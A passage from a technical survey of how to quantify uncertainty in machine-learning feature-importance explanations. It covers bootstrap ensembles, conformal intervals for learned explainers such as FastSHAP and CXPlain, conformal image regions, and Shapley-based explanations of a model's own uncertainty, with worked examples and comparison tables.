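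The intervals for glucose and body mass index overlap, so a few more patients in the training data might have reversed the order of the two features. Both score clearly higher than age. As with an ensemble's intervals, the order can be stable even when the intervals overlap, so Zhu and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the difference between the scores when the order matters.

They then retrained each model on 100 bootstrap samples and recorded the range of each feature's scores. The table gives the average rank correlation between this range and the width of the pessimistic interval.

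| Data | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Breast cancer | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Ionosphere | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Mortality | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The method therefore identifies the features with unstable scores well for forests and moderately well for single trees. Some of this agreement may reflect the size of the scores, since a feature the model hardly uses will have a narrow range under both measures. The correlations also do not show whether the intervals are wide enough to contain the scores from retrained models. Retraining can change the questions in a tree, for example by replacing one thermometer with the other, and intervals based on fixed questions do not account for such changes.

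Zhu and colleagues also tried using the lower end of each interval as the importance score, to stop irrelevant features with many categories from looking important. In artificial data with 5 relevant features out of 50, this raised the chance that a relevant feature outranked an irrelevant one only from 0.82 to 0.83. Computing the scores on examples the individual trees had not trained on gave a higher chance, 0.85.

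### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into intervals with a guaranteed coverage. It can be applied to a learned explainer because the explainer's predictions, the importance scores, have exact values that a developer can compute. The procedure for one feature is as follows:

1. Set aside $k$ inputs that played no part in training the explainer.
2. For each of them, compute the exact score and the size of the explainer's error.
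3. Sort the $k$ errors. For a 90% interval, take the one in position $0.9(k+1)$, rounded up, and call it $q$.
4. For a new input, report the explainer's score plus or minus $q$.

With 99 held-out inputs, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. If it is 0.06, a score of 0.35 gets an interval from 0.29 to 0.41. The reason this works is that the new input comes from the same source as the held-out ones, so its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when someone sorts all 100 errors. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If no two errors are equal, the coverage for a chosen error rate $\alpha$ satisfies

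$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the interval contains the exact score}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) gives these bounds for conformal intervals in general. The bounds hold for any explainer, however bad, but the intervals are wide when the explainer is bad.

The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out inputs and the new one is equally likely. It fails if the developer reuses the explainer's training inputs, if a hospital starts treating a different group of patients, or if someone updates the target model. The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. If newborns make up 5% of patients and their intervals have 40% coverage, 92.6% coverage for everyone else still gives 90% coverage overall.

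The basic method gives every input an interval of the same width. To adapt the width, a developer can divide each error by an estimate of how difficult the input is, find $q$ for these ratios, and multiply $q$ by the estimate for the new input. CXPlain's ensemble already provides such an estimate, the width of its interval. If $q$ is 0.9 and the ensemble's interval for a feature is 0.10 wide, the new interval is the score plus or minus 0.09. This widens the ensemble's interval by a factor of 1.8, as the earlier correction did, but the new interval has a guarantee.

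Step 2 compares the explainer with the exact target, so conformal intervals also cover the errors that the ensemble's spread misses, except those from the removal method.

A 90% interval for each feature does not give 90% confidence in the whole explanation. With 30 features, an average of three intervals per explanation miss the exact score. To cover all 30 scores at once with 90% confidence, a developer can set the interval width using the largest feature error on each held-out input, which makes the intervals wider.

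Alkhatib and colleagues' 2023 intervals around approximated SHAP scores are of this kind. Alkhatib said in a talk that they had tested the approach on 30 public datasets, and that FastSHAP and other fast methods offer no such guarantee. *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2024) estimates the quality of a whole explanation produced by an approximation such as FastSHAP, instead of giving each feature its own interval. This is more convenient for a user who only needs to decide whether to trust an explanation or compute it directly.

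Conformal intervals can also help choose between groups of features. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) applies them to whole modalities, such as images or text, and keeps the $q$ modalities whose intervals have the highest upper ends. The expected value of this selection falls short of the best possible by at most the sum of the selected intervals' widths plus $4q\delta$, where $\delta$ limits how far a modality's Shapley value can differ from the information it carries about the answer.

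### Image regions that preserve the prediction

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for large images, so a developer can't measure the explainer's errors directly. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) avoids this problem by calibrating on the target model's predictions. The method returns a region of the image that should be enough for the target model to predict the same class.

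For each held-out image, the program keeps only the pixels whose importance scores reach some threshold, and sets the rest to a fixed baseline value such as zero. It looks for the highest threshold at which the target model still predicts the original class. A high threshold means that a few top-ranked pixels are enough. The program then chooses a common threshold that is no higher than the individual thresholds of 95% of the held-out images. For a new image, it returns all the pixels whose scores reach the common threshold. (The published formula chooses a position one too high in the sorted list, which lowers the guarantee by about 0.1 percentage points at most for the numbers of images used.)

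Alkhatib and Lowry state that the probability of leaving out a feature needed to preserve the class is at most 5%. This guarantee assumes that the held-out images and the new one are independent draws from the same source. They prove that, with 95% probability, the new image's own threshold is at least as high as the common one. When it is, the returned region contains a smaller region that is enough for the prediction.

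That does not guarantee that the target model predicts the same class from the whole returned region. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, for example, the model may predict "dog" from the dog's head alone but "cat" when the cat's head is added, even if it predicts "dog" from the complete image. The guarantee also applies only when the baseline value replaces the other pixels, so the region might not be enough against a different background.

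The experiments used ResNet50 classifiers and five explanation methods. The table shows results at 95% confidence for two of the methods, using superpixels instead of single pixels. Region sizes are averages, given as a percentage of the image.

| Data | FastSHAP: region | FastSHAP: same class | KernelSHAP: region | KernelSHAP: same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of animal | 24.4% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
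| Dogs and cats | 36.1% | 94.9% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Imagenette | 36.7% | 96.0% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Flowers | 94.8% | 92.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Pet breeds | 56.6% | 90.5% | 95.9% | 96.4% |

FastSHAP's regions preserved the class in 90.5% to 96.0% of the images. With 2,733 test images and 936 held-out images of pets, chance would explain a shortfall of one or two percentage points, but not a shortfall of 4.5 points. With single pixels, the figure was only 84.8% on Imagenette. A user who needs the region itself to preserve the class can check by running the target model on it once.

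KernelSHAP met the 95% target, but its regions explained nothing. They covered an average of 94.5% of each animal image, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points. A standard deviation that large is possible at this average only if every region is either the whole image or empty. The size of the regions therefore matters as much as the guarantee. FastSHAP produced the smallest regions of the five methods on four of the five datasets, which is good evidence that a learned explainer can rank image regions well. Alkhatib and Lowry say the method would also work with CXPlain, but they did not test it.

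### Explanations of a model's uncertainty

Explaining a model's uncertainty is different from measuring how uncertain an explanation is. If a model predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for 5 to 15 days, a doctor may want to know why the range is so wide. A missing blood test might be the reason. Il Idrissi and colleagues answer such questions by using Shapley values to divide the width of a conformal interval among the features. A score of −3 means the feature narrows the range by three days. Each score is a single number that could itself be inaccurate. Calculating the scores exactly requires training a separate model for each of the $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, while sampling $m$ random orders of the features requires at most $m \times d$ models.

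*Explaining Set-Valued Predictions* (2025) similarly uses SHAP to explain the p-values that determine which classes a conformal classifier includes in its answer. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) uses Shapley values to explain a model's uncertainty, then calculates a conformal range for each feature that has a 90% probability of containing the feature's Shapley value for a new input. But the range is the same for every input, so it measures how much the feature's Shapley values vary between inputs, not how accurate any one of them is.

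The two kinds of uncertainty look most alike when someone explains the predictions of several target models. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, note that researchers usually treat the variance of these explanations as uncertainty in the explanation. Under certain conditions, it can also serve as an explanation of the models' uncertainty. The scores must come from a deterministic method that is linear in the prediction, and they must add up to the output. The variance of the output is then

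$$\text{Var}(f) = \sum_i \text{Var}(\phi_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \text{Cov}(\phi_i, \phi_j),$$

where $\text{Cov}$ is the covariance, which is negative when one score tends to be high where the other is low. The method that Schiller and colleagues evaluate uses only the variances of the individual scores.

In the thermometer example, if one target model uses only the first thermometer and another uses only the second, their scores for a patient with a fever are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Each thermometer's score has a variance of 0.0625, and the covariance is −0.0625, so the variance of the output is zero even though the explanation is uncertain. The explainers in a CXPlain ensemble, however, all explain the same target model, so their disagreement gives no direct information about whether that model's prediction is reliable.

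The target model's uncertainty can still serve as a warning. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding an explanation when the target model has seen too little data similar to the input, because the explanation would then describe a poorly supported prediction. This doesn't detect a bad explainer's errors, since the explainer can give wrong scores even when the target model is rightly confident in its prediction.

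### Costs and guarantees

The table lists the extra cost of each method beyond that of producing the explanation itself.

| Source of uncertainty | Method | Extra cost | Guarantee | Use with a learned explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few queries | standard errors from batches | almost none | approximate coverage of the score from unlimited queries | only for its training targets |
| Too few queries | BayesLIME, BayesSHAP, EAGLE | Bayesian regression, and time to select queries | valid if the model is linear near the input | only for its training targets |
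| Explainer's training | bootstrap ensemble | $M$ training runs, $M$ passes per explanation | none | yes |
| Choice between equally accurate target models | retraining on resampled data | $M$ target models, each explained separately | none | yes, with a new explainer for each model |
| Small leaves in a tree | interval-valued SHAP | no retraining | for one tree, covers any effect of $s$ added examples if the questions stay the same | no |
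| Explainer's total error against the exact scores | conformal intervals | exact scores for held-out inputs | chosen coverage on average, for exchangeable inputs | yes |
| Whether the top-ranked features are enough | conformal image regions | threshold search on held-out images | region contains a sufficient part with the chosen probability | yes, tested with FastSHAP |
| Removal method | repeating the explanation with another method | new removal effects and a new explainer | none | yes |
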